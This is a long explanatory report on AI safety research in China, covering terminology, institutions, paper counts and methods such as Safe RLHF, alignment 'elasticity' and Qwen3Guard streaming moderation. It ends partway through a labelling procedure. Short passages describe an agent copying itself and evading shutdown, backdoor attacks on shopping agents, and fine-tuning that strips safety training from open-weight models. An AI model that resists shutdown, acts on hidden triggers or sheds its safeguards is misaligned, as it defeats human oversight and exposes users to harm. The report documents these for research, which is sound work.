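# AI Safety Research in China: Its Likely Development and Whether Its Methods Will Be Shared Abroad

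## What AI safety research in China covers, and what sharing it means

AI safety research is technical work on keeping artificial intelligence from causing serious harm. Some of it deals with people who misuse AI, for instance to write malicious software, and some with AI systems that might do harm nobody asked for. In China, universities, state-backed laboratories and companies all do this research, though *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* (Elmgren, Singer and Guest, 2025) judged the field far less mature there than in the United States. Chinese companies also publish some of the strongest AI models that anyone can download, so what Chinese researchers learn about making these models safe matters to people who run them in other countries.

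The international discussion is mostly about frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models of the day. Frontier AI safety research is technical work on preventing severe harm from these models, whether through deliberate misuse or loss of human control. The term used in Chinese discussions is broader.

### One word for safety and security

That word is *anquan* (安全), which means both "safety" and "security". Concordia AI's *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024), a survey by a Beijing social enterprise that works on AI safety, separates the two English terms. Safety is protection against broadly harmful consequences of AI, such as accidents and misuse. Security is protection of the AI system itself against attack, for example by guarding a model's files against theft. Translators of *anquan* have to choose between the two. The Chinese drafters of a national standard chose "security"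 for its official English title, according to a note in *Basic security requirements for generative artificial intelligence service*, a translation of the draft by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). The translators use "safety" in most places.

In Chinese policy the word also covers "content security", which is control over politically sensitive output. This is partly because the Cyberspace Administration of China, the Communist Party's main internet regulator, both polices online content and leads on AI rules and standards. In *China's GenAI Content Security Standard*, Bit Wise found 31 "security risks" in five categories in the May 2024 draft of the same standard. The draft sets the most rigorous tests for the first category, which includes "undermining national unity and social stability". It built on a technical document from February 2024 but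 dropped its passage telling developers to watch for models that deceive humans, copy themselves or help to make biological weapons.

Research that counts as AI *anquan* in China can fall outside frontier safety. According to China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025), a key body in the drafting of the standard wrote part of a set of sample test questions sold as a supplement to it. The questions test, among other things, whether a model treats Taiwan's democratisation as undermining national unity. If a researcher ran ten chatbots through these questions and published the scores, a Chinese count of safety research would include the study, but a count of frontier safety research would not, since the scores have no bearing on weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control.

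Chinese research does not always separate AI safety from national values and image. Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed institute, built a test called FLAMES that checks for both ordinary harmlessness and Chinese values such as harmony, and Concordia AI lists it among notable frontier safety papers. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) reports that several Chinese testing bodies check for output that harms the national image as well as for advice on making dangerous chemicals.

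Analysts disagree about how far "AI safety" means the same thing in China as it does abroad. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the American AI company Anthropic, wrote in 2025 that China cares about the same safety risks as people in his own circle. China Media Project counters that the Chinese state puts political security first, and that 10 of the 17 companies behind a much-praised safety pledge of December 2024 also contributed to the content standard. Both sides can cite documents, but not all of these are binding. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, observe that control of sensitive content has been the core driver of China's binding AI rules. The warnings about weapons and loss of human control that impressed them are in the AI Safety Governance Framework, which is not binding. As of late 2025, frontier risk was well established in Chinese research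 and official guidance, but much less so in Chinese law.

### The basic technical terms

**Misuse** occurs when a person deliberately uses a model to cause harm, such as by asking a coding model to help break into a company's network. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* reports that a major state-affiliated think tank tested coding models for this and found that most lacked sufficient safeguards. Logogram's *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* recounts that Zhang Bo, a founder of the AI field in China, distinguishes misuse (滥用, *lanyong*) from accidents (误用, *wuyong*). He would address misuse through law and public scrutiny, and accidents through rigorous testing and supervision throughout development.

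**Loss of control** occurs when an AI system acts outside human direction and people cannot readily correct or stop it. For example, an AI agent (a model that carries out tasks on its own) might copy itself to other machines and keep running after its operators try to shut it down.

**Alignment** means shaping a model so that it behaves as people intend. In the best-known method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a model's answers, and further training makes the model more likely to give the kind they preferred. Concordia AI's alignment category also includes "unlearning", in which researchers try to remove particular knowledge or behaviour from a trained model.

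An **evaluation** is a structured test of what a model can do or how it behaves. For instance, Shanghai AI Laboratory's SALAD-Bench has over 200 questions on subjects including biological and chemical harms and cyberattacks. A fixed test like this, which lets people compare models, is called a benchmark. Evaluations vary considerably in depth. Bit Wise points out that the draft content standard required only plain questions and answers, without any attempt to trick the model, so a model could pass and still comply when a user rephrased a request it had refused.

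A **guard model** is a separate model that screens the inputs or outputs of another. The draft standard had developers use classifiers, which are models that sort text into categories, alongside keyword lists and human monitors to catch forbidden material during operation. The technique isn't specific to politics, and with different training examples, the same kind of filter can block questions about nerve agents instead of questions about Tiananmen. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI made a similar argument about regulation in *AI Policy in China*, writing that the filings and self-assessments Chinese regulators now use for social stability and data security could also serve for frontier risks if the regulators came to worry about them.

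**Open weights** are model parameters that a developer publishes for anyone to download. These parameters are the numbers, set during training, that determine how the model responds. The developer usually keeps the training data and code private. When the Chinese company Moonshot AI unveiled its Kimi K3 model in July 2026, it promised to release the full weights within ten days. Scientific American explained that this would let other organisations host and modify the model themselves.

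### How frontier risks entered Chinese research

China's State Council issued its national AI plan on 20 July 2017; DigiChina's *China's 'New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan'* (2017) gives the full text in English. The plan called for "safe, reliable, and controllable" AI, in the wording of the commentary *China's Artificial Intelligence Revolution*. In *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly*, Sheehan (2024) concludes from the contexts in which senior leaders used the phrase over the years that they had national security and sovereign control of the technology in mind, so the phrase mostly did not refer to frontier safety.

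Scientists in China began to voice concern about catastrophe from AI around 2020. In 2021 a group that included Gao Wen, a dean at Peking University and a government adviser, published a paper on artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with abilities as broad as a human's. They argued that if such a system began to improve itself, the result would be catastrophic unless people had prepared countermeasures. Logogram finds the paper meandering and in places confused, so it matters more for showing who was worried than for any technical advance. In September 2021 an expert committee of the science ministry included human control of AI in a set of ethical norms. The first binding AI rules followed within about a year and dealt with recommendation algorithms and deepfakes.

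AI safety became a central subject in the Chinese field within months of OpenAI releasing ChatGPT in late 2022. In May 2023 Chinese academics and industry leaders signed an international statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. In June the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence gave a full day of its conference to frontier safety. In November the Chinese government signed the Bletchley Declaration at a British summit on frontier AI. Research output also rose. Concordia AI counted about 6 Chinese frontier safety papers a month from spring to autumn 2023 and nearly 15 a month in the following half-year. That count includes only papers on large models or on AI for science, so some of the rise may come from teams that moved existing work from small models to large ones.

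At its Third Plenum in July 2024, a meeting that sets economic and social policy for years ahead, the Party leadership issued a decision calling for a system to supervise AI *anquan*. Sheehan takes the word to refer to large-scale threats to public safety, because the clause appears near passages on biosafety and disaster relief and the decision covers AI-generated content elsewhere. The official explainer covered jobs, privacy and international norms.

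The frontier theme has become more prominent since then. In February 2025, a group of institutions launched the China AI Safety and Development Association as the country's counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes. Concordia AI's newsletter, *AI Safety in China*, reported in September 2026 that China's AI regulator had flagged both loss of control and the use of AI in biology as risks. It is less clear how urgent Chinese institutions consider loss of control. The think tank that tested the coding models acknowledged the risk in a comprehensive safety report but ranked it a medium-to-low priority because it seemed unlikely in the near term.

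### Six things that can be shared

"Sharing safety research" can mean handing over any of six things, which differ in who controls them and who could use them.

| What changes hands | Who decides on release | Who could use it |
|---|---|---|
| An idea in a paper | The researchers and their employer | Anyone with the skill and computing power to rebuild the method |
| Code, data or a benchmark | The team or institution that holds it | Anyone with a model to run it on |
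| Model weights | The developer, unless the state objects | Anyone with enough hardware, including people who want the safeguards gone |
| Results of tests on a named model | Whoever ran the tests; for a closed model, often also the developer | Customers, regulators and other developers, until the model changes |
| Reports of incidents or vulnerabilities | The finder and the affected company, within any reporting rules | People who defend the same system, and people who attack it |
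| Know-how that nobody has written down | The people who have it, and their employers | Those who work beside them |

Ideas are the easiest part of research to share, but it can be hard to tell which country they came from. The Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, listed a paper on unlearning by ByteDance's Responsible AI team among the best machine-learning safety papers of 2023. ByteDance is a Chinese company, but Concordia AI left it off its map of safety groups in Chinese cities because researchers based in the United States had done the work.

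Sharing code saves recipients from having to rebuild it and makes results easier to compare. Elmgren and colleagues note that Shanghai AI Laboratory ran its 2025 tests for frontier risks with Inspect, software written by the British government's AI safety institute. Benchmarks are less neutral than software, so a foreign laboratory that adopted FLAMES would get its questions on harmony along with those on harm. In July 2024, Shanghai AI Laboratory and several policy advisers proposed that governments fund risk assessment tools of this sort, along with resource libraries, as global public goods and spread them widely.

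A developer's choice about whether to release weights can change from one model to the next. Alibaba kept its Qwen-3.7 model closed, then announced in July 2026 that Qwen-3.8 would be open, according to *AI Under Heaven—01*, a newsletter of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI). The state has so far allowed such releases. Tech Policy Press' *Will China Crack Down on Open Weight Models* infers from the open distribution of Kimi K3 and two other leading models that officials in Beijing saw no unacceptable risk in it. Xi Jinping also endorsed "open source and openness" in July 2026, but ASPI traces the slogan to the 2017 plan and reads it as a broad term for sharing technology, which would still allow frontier models to be withheld. China has since introduced new export controls on AI, but Concordia AI wrote in October 2026 that these were "not the end of open weight".

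*Beyond the Binary* (2026) stresses that a release of weights cannot be undone and that other people can retrain the model to get around its safeguards. Releasing weights also shares only part of the developer's safety research. The model has been through alignment training, but the developer usually does not release the data and procedure, so others cannot simply repeat that training on another model. A published guard model is the exception, because its weights are themselves the safety method and anyone can use them to protect a different system.

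Open weights also let outsiders test a model without asking its maker. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* describes one such evaluation, of GLM-5.2 from the Chinese company Z.ai. A company that keeps its weights private has more control over who tests its model. To get a licence for a public chatbot, Chinese developers must give the authorities their test questions and their list of blocked keywords, and the authorities run their own tests before launch. None of this material helps anyone abroad unless somebody publishes it. Published results are useful only to people who trust the tester, which may be why Zhou Bowen, the director of Shanghai AI Laboratory, proposed in March 2026 that countries explore recognising each other's evaluations. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26* reports that he made the proposal at the first meeting of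 a new standards group that he chairs.

The effect of sharing reports of incidents and vulnerabilities depends heavily on who sees them first. A developer can use a report of a prompt that defeats a model's safeguards to fix them, but an attacker who reads it before the fix can exploit the weakness. Open-weight models are harder to protect because a fix does not reach the copies people have already downloaded and built on. Concordia AI's *2024 in Review* says that the first version of the Governance Framework, from September 2024, advocated tracking and sharing AI safety incidents. A Chinese standards body later issued guidelines for AI emergencies, but Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23* found that they mention frontier risks only briefly.

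Unwritten know-how moves mainly with people. Zhou Bowen, for example, spent over a decade at IBM in the United States before he led AI work in China. Such knowledge is hard to show, but testing under the content standard provides an example. The draft standard required 2,000 test questions and a refusal rate above 95% on questions that a model should decline. NetEase, a Chinese company that sells compliance services, recommends 5,000 to 10,000 questions and a refusal rate of at least 97%, because provincial offices of the regulator often want more than the text requires. Bit Wise could report this only because NetEase had put it in writing. A foreign developer relying on the standard alone, even in a perfect translation, would not have known to prepare more than 2,000 questions.

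## Who does the research and how much they publish

Much of China's AI safety expertise is at universities and state-backed laboratories in Beijing and Shanghai. In 2024 Concordia AI identified 11 key groups in frontier safety research, most of them at universities. Groups at ByteDance and Microsoft's research arm in Asia were also on the list, but companies generally play a smaller part. In *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, an account of the World Artificial Intelligence Conference (WAIC) in Shanghai, Graylin, Triolo and colleagues (2026) write that China's leading developers tend to treat safety as a matter of complying with rules rather than as a research priority of their own.

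### Shanghai AI Laboratory

ChinaTalk's *China's AI Safety Money Problem* credits Shanghai AI Laboratory with about one in ten of the papers in Concordia AI's database of Chinese frontier safety research. The laboratory has a safety programme, but it also trains general-purpose models, including the InternLM language models. According to ChinaTalk, none of China's largest state-backed institutions works mainly on safety, and the laboratory comes closest.

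Tests make up a large part of the laboratory's output. Besides SALAD-Bench and FLAMES, it developed OpenCompass, which runs hundreds of benchmarks on language models and on models that also handle images. Researchers can use it to compare successive generations of models under the same conditions. Elmgren and colleagues report that in July 2025 the laboratory, in partnership with Concordia AI, published a strategy for reducing frontier risks along with results from its own evaluations. In 2026 it released a safety platform called Shu'an.

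Paul Triolo, who wrote the part on safety institutions in Graylin et al., argues that training models makes the laboratory better at testing them. An outsider who questions a finished chatbot sees only its answers, while people who have trained large models know how to work with saved versions from earlier in training and with a model's internal signals. They are also more likely to notice when a model scores well only because it saw the test questions during training.

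The laboratory would have a conflict of interest, since it would be judging its own competitors. It also has no known legal right to examine their models. Triolo sees little public evidence that the laboratory could demand access to unreleased models from Alibaba, Tencent, DeepSeek, Zhipu or Baidu, or that its findings automatically affect regulatory approval. The lack of a right to access matters mainly for closed models and for open-weight models before release, since the laboratory can study published weights without permission.

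Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities of the Coming U.S.-China AI* finds that in both China and the United States, the people who know most about testing models often lack authority, and those who have it lack the capacity to test frontier models. In 2026, Graylin and colleagues found that Chinese regulators were still concerned mainly with content.

The laboratory has more influence over standards. Its director, Zhou Bowen, chairs the AI safety working group of TC260, China's national cybersecurity standards committee. ChinaTalk calls this group arguably the most consequential AI safety body in the country. Its vice-chairs include officials from the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT) and a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security, according to Concordia AI. TC260's priorities for 2026 include safety standards for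 AI agents. Zhou can therefore help decide what safety standards Chinese models should meet, although his laboratory can't require companies to hand over their models.

### Universities and other institutions

Tsinghua University in Beijing has both technical and policy researchers. Its technical groups have mostly studied how models fail under attack. One worked with the company RealAI to test whether manipulated images could mislead Google's Bard and OpenAI's GPT-4V. The university's Institute for AI International Governance advises on Chinese rules, analyses those of other countries, and has worked on international standards for evaluations. Its head, Xue Lan, is an outside adviser to the State Council.

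At Peking University, Yang Yaodong has written about aligning AI with the needs of society and about having a weaker model correct a stronger one. A second group there found that it could read a model's representation of beliefs from its internal activity. Peking researchers and WeChat's AI team used "backdoors", hidden triggers that make a model misbehave when they appear in its input, to successfully attack agents that shop online.

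The language-processing group at Fudan University in Shanghai has published on unlearning, hidden marks that identify AI-written text, and how safely models use software tools. A separate Fudan centre does the university's policy work and issued Yao Xu and colleagues' *Global Artificial Intelligence Governance Trends* (2026) for a forum at WAIC. A count of technical papers would include only the language-processing group's work.

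The Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance acts as a safety institute for the city of Beijing. Its director is Zeng Yi, a professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences who has warned the UN Security Council about extinction risks from AI. His group produced ForesightSafety Bench, a benchmark that covers autonomous agents, robots, AI in science, and catastrophic risks. According to Singer and colleagues, the institute also appears to run safety evaluations of Chinese models.

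CAICT is a think tank under the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, and its safety work is closer to a service for industry than to academic research. ChinAI (2026), a newsletter that translates Chinese writing on AI, reports that CAICT invited companies to register for a first batch of safety assessments in 2026. It also reports that CAICT had earlier tested fifteen models and found that all of them "hallucinated", or stated falsehoods as facts, more than 10% of the time. The result is useful to customers and falls within *anquan*, but it has little to do with frontier risk.

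Concordia AI is independent of the state bodies. Brian Tse founded and leads it, according to *Chinese AI*, The Cognitive Revolution's interview with him. It produces an annual survey and a newsletter, and runs a platform that monitors frontier risks in AI models. It launched the platform's second version in July 2026. Because Concordia AI also works with Shanghai AI Laboratory, it has a stake in the field whose growth it measures. But it has published its database and selection rules, so others can check its counts.

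Triolo sees a division of labour in which Shanghai builds the technical tools for testing models and Beijing works out which risks to test for and why. This fits Shanghai AI Laboratory and the Tsinghua governance institute well, but work in the two cities overlaps. The ForesightSafety Bench test comes from Beijing, CAICT runs assessments there, and Tsinghua's technical groups attack models directly, while the chair of the national working group on AI safety standards comes from the Shanghai laboratory. Triolo's division is a better guide to what the leading institutions emphasise than to where the work takes place.

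### CnAISDA, the network that represents them abroad

Britain and the United States announced government AI safety institutes at the Bletchley summit in November 2023, which left foreign governments unsure which of several Chinese institutions was their counterpart. In October 2024 Elmgren and Guest's *Chinese AISI Counterparts* compared Chinese institutions on a safety institute's three core functions: technical research and evaluations, standards, and international cooperation. CAICT, Shanghai AI Laboratory and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI) each covered all three.

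The idea of a Chinese institute had come up at BAAI's conference in June 2024, where several Chinese panellists responded warmly to comments by Max Tegmark, a prominent US-based AI researcher. Singer and colleagues describe what followed as a contest. New institutions appeared in Beijing and Shanghai, along with websites that claimed to represent China's safety institute. In September, Zeng Yi showed a slide at the United Nations naming a "China AI Development and Safety Research Network". Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025) reports that the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) officially launched in February 2025, during the Paris AI Action Summit.

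CnAISDA is a network of existing organisations, including Tsinghua, BAAI, CAICT and Shanghai AI Laboratory, which each keep their own identity and work. This spared the government from picking a winner among them. Canada, France and India also chose networks. The most surprising member is the China Center for Information Industry Development, an industry ministry body with little background in AI. Singer and colleagues suggest that it may provide administrative support, or may represent the interests of industrial development alongside the safety experts.

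As of June 2025, CnAISDA did not appear to have its own staff, research teams or budget, whereas the British institute had started with £50 million a year and over 100 full-time staff. CnAISDA's address and telephone number were at Tsinghua, and its website seemed to exist only in English. Its name also varies with the audience, with "safety" before "development" in English and after it in Chinese.

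Four people stand out in Singer and colleagues' account:

- **Andrew Yao** is China's only winner of the Turing Award, one of the highest honours in computer science. He told WAIC in 2024 that humans would be "eliminated" by AI if they did nothing.
- **Xue Lan** chaired the committee that wrote the science ministry's 2021 ethical norms.
- **Fu Ying** is a former vice minister of foreign affairs. The website does not mention her, but she announced CnAISDA in Paris and in a newspaper article.
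- **Zeng Yi** signed the 2023 statement on extinction risk and advised on the International AI Safety Report, a scientific review led by the Canadian researcher Yoshua Bengio.

All four were already well known abroad, which suited CnAISDA to its main task of representing China in international discussions. Singer and colleagues wrote in 2025 that CnAISDA did not test models itself, although several of its members did, and they think the government supported it largely to gain a place in global discussions. A body with power to test, by contrast, could have put new requirements on Chinese developers at a time when leaders wanted AI to drive economic growth. This explanation is plausible but rests on inference. Fu said that CnAISDA had government support without making clear which part of the government gave it.

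Since then CnAISDA has become more visible inside China. In July 2025 it hosted WAIC's first plenary session on AI safety, according to Concordia AI's *Special Edition*. Elmgren and colleagues write that CnAISDA also reissued CAICT's company safety commitments under its own name, with slightly more emphasis on frontier risks, but DeepSeek was absent from the new round. There is little sign that CnAISDA has begun testing models, and it probably still leaves that to other institutions, including its members. In July 2026 Triolo still described it as a network and discussed evaluations as the work of those institutions.

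### Counting frontier safety papers

Concordia AI has tracked Chinese frontier safety papers since April 2023. In the 2024 edition of its survey, it counted published papers and preprints, which researchers post before peer review. It included only papers on large models and AI for science that had a substantial contribution from Chinese authors. It sorted them into alignment, robustness (resistance to attacks and other disturbances), systemic safety (wider risks such as cyberattacks, misuse of AI in science, and deepfakes), and monitoring, which includes evaluations and interpretability (the study of how a model works internally).

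Alignment was the most popular area in 2024. Interpretability lagged well behind, partly because much Chinese work on it used models too small to qualify.

Concordia AI identified the key groups by looking at the last two or three authors on each paper, who have usually guided the research. A group qualified if one such author appeared on at least three frontier safety papers. Output was rising, but the number of groups fell from 13 in the 2023 edition to 11 in 2024 because Concordia AI had tightened its criteria. Its definition of a Chinese group is fairly wide and includes Microsoft Research Asia and ByteDance's US-based researchers.

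ZDNet Korea's *말로만 끝내지 않는 中…AI 안전 논문 폭증에 연구그룹 '3배' 늘었다* (2025) gives figures from the next edition. The Cognitive Revolution's *Nathan Goes to China* gives a more recent figure from Concordia AI's online database.

| Period | Papers a month | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Seven months from April 2023 | 6 | Concordia AI |
| Following six months | Nearly 15 | Concordia AI |
| Starting average in the 2025 edition | 11 | ZDNet Korea |
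| Average a year later | 26 | ZDNet Korea |
| Mid-2026 | 50 to 60 | The Cognitive Revolution |

The drop from 15 to 11 papers a month probably reflects a difference in averaging rather than a real decline. The first two rows average about 10 papers a month over the full thirteen months, so the 11 looks like a yearly average that includes the slow months of 2023.

The Korea Times' *The art of not making an AI safety deal with China* reports, citing Concordia AI's July 2026 edition, that monthly output rose by roughly 60% between June 2025 and April 2026. If output had reached 50 to 60 papers a month by April 2026, it would have started at about 31 to 38. That is above the previous year's average of 26, as expected if output was rising throughout. The figures are therefore compatible, assuming Concordia AI kept its selection rules much the same.

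The size of the overall increase depends on the starting point. The Cognitive Revolution describes a more than tenfold rise from "a couple" of papers a month in 2023. Starting from Concordia AI's own average of 6 papers a month, the rise is about eight- to tenfold. Either way, the field has grown quickly from a very small base. By the estimate of Nathan Labenz, who hosts The Cognitive Revolution, the United States and other English-speaking countries produce between 50 and a few hundred papers a month. That range is too wide to show whether China is behind, let alone by how much.

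ZDNet Korea reports that the number of active groups also tripled in the 2025 edition, and that Chinese researchers had begun serious work on subjects they had barely touched before, such as aligning systems more capable than humans and detecting deception by AI. Later issues of Concordia AI's newsletter show a similar spread. In late 2025, the newsletter highlighted papers on safer AI models for protein research and on measuring whether agents copy themselves. *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* featured work on agent security and interpretability in 2026. These are selected examples, so they don't show each subject's share of the total research.

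### The count of responsible AI papers

Stanford University's AI Index, an annual collection of statistics on the field, instead counts papers on "responsible AI" at selected conferences. CIW's *China closes the AI model gap but trails the U.S. on investment* (2026) reports that the 2026 edition found 812 such papers from China in 2025, against 394 from the United States. A year earlier, the United States had led by 788 to 322, and it remained ahead in the total for 2019 to 2025.

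Responsible AI, as CIW describes it, is much broader than frontier safety and includes bias and governance as well as alignment and interpretability. The AI Index could count a conference paper on gender bias in a small model that sorts job applications, but Concordia AI would leave it out. The AI Index would not count a preprint on whether a large model helps people make nerve agents unless one of its selected conferences accepted the paper.

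The difference in scope has a large effect on the totals. Concordia AI's count of 26 to 60 papers a month would come to roughly 300 to 700 a year. The AI Index has a higher Chinese total for 2025, 812 papers, even though it covers only selected conferences, so many of those papers presumably have nothing to do with frontier safety. The 812 figure is therefore the wrong count to use as evidence that China has overtaken the United States in preventing loss of control.

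One year's figures seem too little evidence for CIW's claim that the 2025 reversal is a structural shift in Chinese research. The Chinese total rose about two and a half times while the American total fell by exactly half, and it seems unlikely that American researchers halved their work on the subject within a year. Part of the change may come from where researchers submitted their papers, or from how the AI Index selected conferences and classified papers. A second year of data would help settle this.

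Neither count measures the quality of the research. A paper that introduces a new way to train safer models counts the same as one that adds fifty questions to an existing benchmark. In 2024 Concordia AI tried to assess quality by looking at the people who led the research. In 8 of its 11 key groups, at least one leading author had won or been nominated for a best-paper award at a major conference, or ranked among the top 2% of scientists in their field by citations. But those honours could be for earlier work on other subjects, and Concordia AI called the measures incomplete and lagging.

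According to CIW, China produced 17.8% of the world's AI papers in 2024 but received 20.6% of the citations. Safety papers are a small part of those totals and could be much better or worse than the average.

The Cognitive Revolution describes the opening of a safety institute at "China's premier university", where presenters credited earlier work by the British government's institute and by American groups including METR and Redwood Research. It also says that many Chinese papers seem to match Western ones almost one to one. If that is typical, a good part of the growth since 2023 comes from researchers who repeat or extend foreign studies. Such work can still be valuable, for instance when a team checks whether a problem first seen in an American model also occurs in DeepSeek or Qwen.

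## Safety methods developed in China and how they work

Much Chinese work on alignment starts from the problem of making a model safe without making it refuse so many requests that it becomes useless. Researchers at Peking University proposed an influential solution in 2023, and later Chinese work has addressed the problems it left open: safety training that wears off, harmful text that still gets through, and models that don't reason about danger before they answer.

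### Separate scores for helpfulness and harm

In ordinary reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), raters pick the better of two answers, but "better" can mean two things. When someone asks how to become a serial killer, a detailed answer is more helpful and a refusal is more harmless, so the choice depends on which of the two the rater has in mind. Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, collected the two judgements separately. Their procedure has four steps:

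1. Raters mark each answer as safe or harmful, using 14 categories of harm that range from hate speech to animal abuse. They then rank the answers to each prompt twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness.
2. The researchers use the helpfulness rankings to train a reward model, which gives more helpful answers a higher score.
3. They use the harmlessness rankings and the safety marks to train a cost model, which aims to give harmful answers a positive score and safe answers a negative one.
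4. They then train the language model to earn as much reward as possible while keeping its cost within a limit.

Splitting the question made the raters' job easier. They agreed with each other 69.0% of the time on helpfulness and 66.5% on safety, compared with 61.7% when they gave a single overall preference.

The fourth step is a constrained optimisation problem. Write *R* for the average reward of the model's answers, *C* for their average cost, and θ for the model's parameters. The researchers look for parameters that solve

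$$\max_{\theta} \; R(\theta) \quad \text{subject to} \quad C(\theta) + d \le 0$$

The number *d* sets how strict the limit is. With *d* = 3, for example, the average cost has to be −3 or lower. To solve the problem, the researchers turn the limit into a penalty, using a standard technique called the Lagrangian method:

$$\min_{\theta} \; \max_{\lambda \ge 0} \; \big[ -R(\theta) + \lambda \, (C(\theta) + d) \big]$$

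The multiplier λ acts as a price on harm. If the model exceeds the limit, the price goes up and training concentrates on safety. If the model is comfortably within the limit, the price falls and training can concentrate on helpfulness. Training alternates between updating the model and updating the price, with this rule for the price:

$$\ln \lambda_{\text{new}} = \ln \lambda_{\text{old}} + \alpha \, \lambda_{\text{old}} \, (C + d)$$

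Here α controls the size of each step. In their third round of training, Dai and colleagues started with λ = 1 and used α = 0.04 and *d* = 3. Suppose the model's recent answers have an average cost of −1. This is below zero, so it counts as safe, but it is above the limit of −3, and *C* + *d* = 2. The logarithm of λ rises from 0 to 0.04 × 1 × 2 = 0.08, which raises λ to about 1.08. Because the training divides the weights of the two aims by 1 + λ, the weight on safety rises from 50% to 52%. If the average cost had been −5 instead, λ would have fallen to about 0.92 and the weight on safety to 48%. Training repeats these small steps many times.

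A simpler approach would be to give harm a fixed weight. The researchers tried seven fixed weights, from 0.01 to 100. Very low and very high weights improved one aim but worsened the other, and even the moderate ones did worse than the adjustable weight.

The team tested the method on Alpaca-7B, a small chat model with 7 billion parameters, in three rounds of training. From the second round on, they also searched for prompts that still produced harmful answers (red-teaming) and added these to the training. Human raters judged 53.08% of the model's answers harmful at the start and 2.45% at the end. They also found the final model more helpful. Its helpfulness rating rose by 364 points on the Elo scale, which is also used in chess. A gain of that size would usually mean that the final model wins about nine in ten comparisons with the original.

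The researchers compiled the evaluation prompts themselves, partly from their own red-teaming, so the 2.45% may be too optimistic for unfamiliar kinds of attack. They also trained and tested only on single questions and answers, not longer conversations.

A deeper limitation is that the method constrains only the average cost of the model's answers, which can hide rare disasters. If nine answers have a cost of −4 and the tenth has a cost of +5, the average is −3.1 and the model meets the limit, although one answer in ten is harmful. The team first required every answer to be safe, but reinforcement learning has no straightforward way to guarantee this for all possible answers.

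Dai and colleagues released their code and all the training data, including the red-teaming prompts. They acknowledged that someone could use the data to train a harmful model by reversing the objective.

Later researchers have changed most parts of the method:

- *Enhancing LLM Safety via Constrained Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) applies the constraint to a simpler form of training that learns directly from ranked answers.
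- *Safe RLHF-V* (2025) extends the method to models that handle images, and keeps the same update rule for λ.
- *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) uses a fixed penalty where the original adjusts its multiplier during training.
- *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) leaves the model's weights alone and makes the trade-off while the model is writing.

The last of these also describes two alternatives to limiting the average harm score. HC-RLHF uses a safety guarantee that holds with high confidence. RAD limits the whole distribution of harm scores, so that many harmless answers are less able to offset a few very harmful ones.

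### Why safety training wears off

The 2.45% figure is for the model before anyone outside the laboratory modified it. Anyone who downloads open weights can train the model further, and other researchers had already found that a small amount of such fine-tuning can undo safety training, even when the new examples are harmless. *Language Models Resist Alignment* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2024), by a Peking University team that included several of the Safe RLHF researchers, offers an explanation. It argues that models have "elasticity", a tendency to return towards the behaviour they learned first when something disturbs them.

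The theory treats a language model as a way of compressing text, since a model that predicts a text well can be used to store it in fewer bits. The model is trained on a huge pre-training dataset, mostly general text, and a much smaller alignment dataset. According to the team's theorem, when the model is then trained on a little new data, its fit to the alignment data worsens faster than its fit to the pre-training data, by a factor roughly equal to the ratio of the two datasets' sizes. If the pre-training dataset is 1,000 times as large, the fit to the alignment data worsens about 1,000 times as fast.

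Ji and colleagues compare this to two springs joined end to end. The same force pulls on both, but the weaker spring, which represents the alignment data, stretches further.

The exact ratio is not a reliable forecast, because the theorem assumes a particular statistical distribution for the data, which the team names as its main theoretical weakness. The theorem also assumes that the model compresses all the datasets together, while developers train on them one after another.

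The experiments give more direct evidence. The first tested whether a model is easier to move back than forward. The team fine-tuned three Llama models on three datasets and saved copies at three points during training. They then trained earlier copies to imitate later ones, and later copies to imitate earlier ones. Going backwards gave a lower training error in all 27 comparisons. The gap was sometimes large (0.16 against 0.20 for one pair) and sometimes tiny (0.1719 against 0.1721), so the consistent direction is more convincing than the size of the effect.

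The second experiment tested the springing back directly. The researchers trained two models, Gemma-2B and Llama2-7B, on between 1,000 and 10,000 safe dialogues, then on between 100 and 2,000 unsafe ones. They measured safety with the cost model from Safe RLHF. The models trained on more safe dialogues started out safer, but their safety dropped faster once the unsafe training began, before the decline slowed. The same pattern appeared when the researchers used positive and negative film reviews instead of safe and unsafe dialogues.

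The initial drop was steeper in larger models and in models with more pre-training data. This would be bad news for frontier developers if the trend continued, but the largest models in the size comparison had only 7 billion parameters. The team also did not follow any model through its whole development because of the cost.

The finding matters most for open-weight models. Ji and colleagues warn that better techniques for reversing alignment would make it much easier to get harmful output from them. They suggest removing harmful text before pre-training, so that models have less harmful behavior to revert to, but consider this expensive. Their experiments use public models and datasets, so others can check the work fairly easily.

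### Checking a reply while the model writes it

Because a guard model is separate from the main model, it still works if the main model's safety training fades, as long as the operator leaves it on. However, most guard models can only check a complete reply, and chatbots show their replies word by word, so the user has already seen the whole reply by the time the guard model has checked it.

Alibaba's Qwen team designed Qwen3Guard to deal with this. *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (Zhao, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) describes two versions. One classifies the safety of a complete prompt or reply. The other, called Stream, checks the user's prompt and then each token (a word or part of a word) of the reply as the main model produces it. If Stream finds a problem, the surrounding software can stop the reply partway through.

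Training the streaming version requires knowing exactly where a harmful reply becomes harmful, and people don't agree well on this at the level of single words. The team therefore automated the labelling:

1. They take a reply already known to be harmful and cut it off after each token in turn.
2. Several language models continue each fragment, and the version of Qwen3Guard that reads complete texts judges the results.
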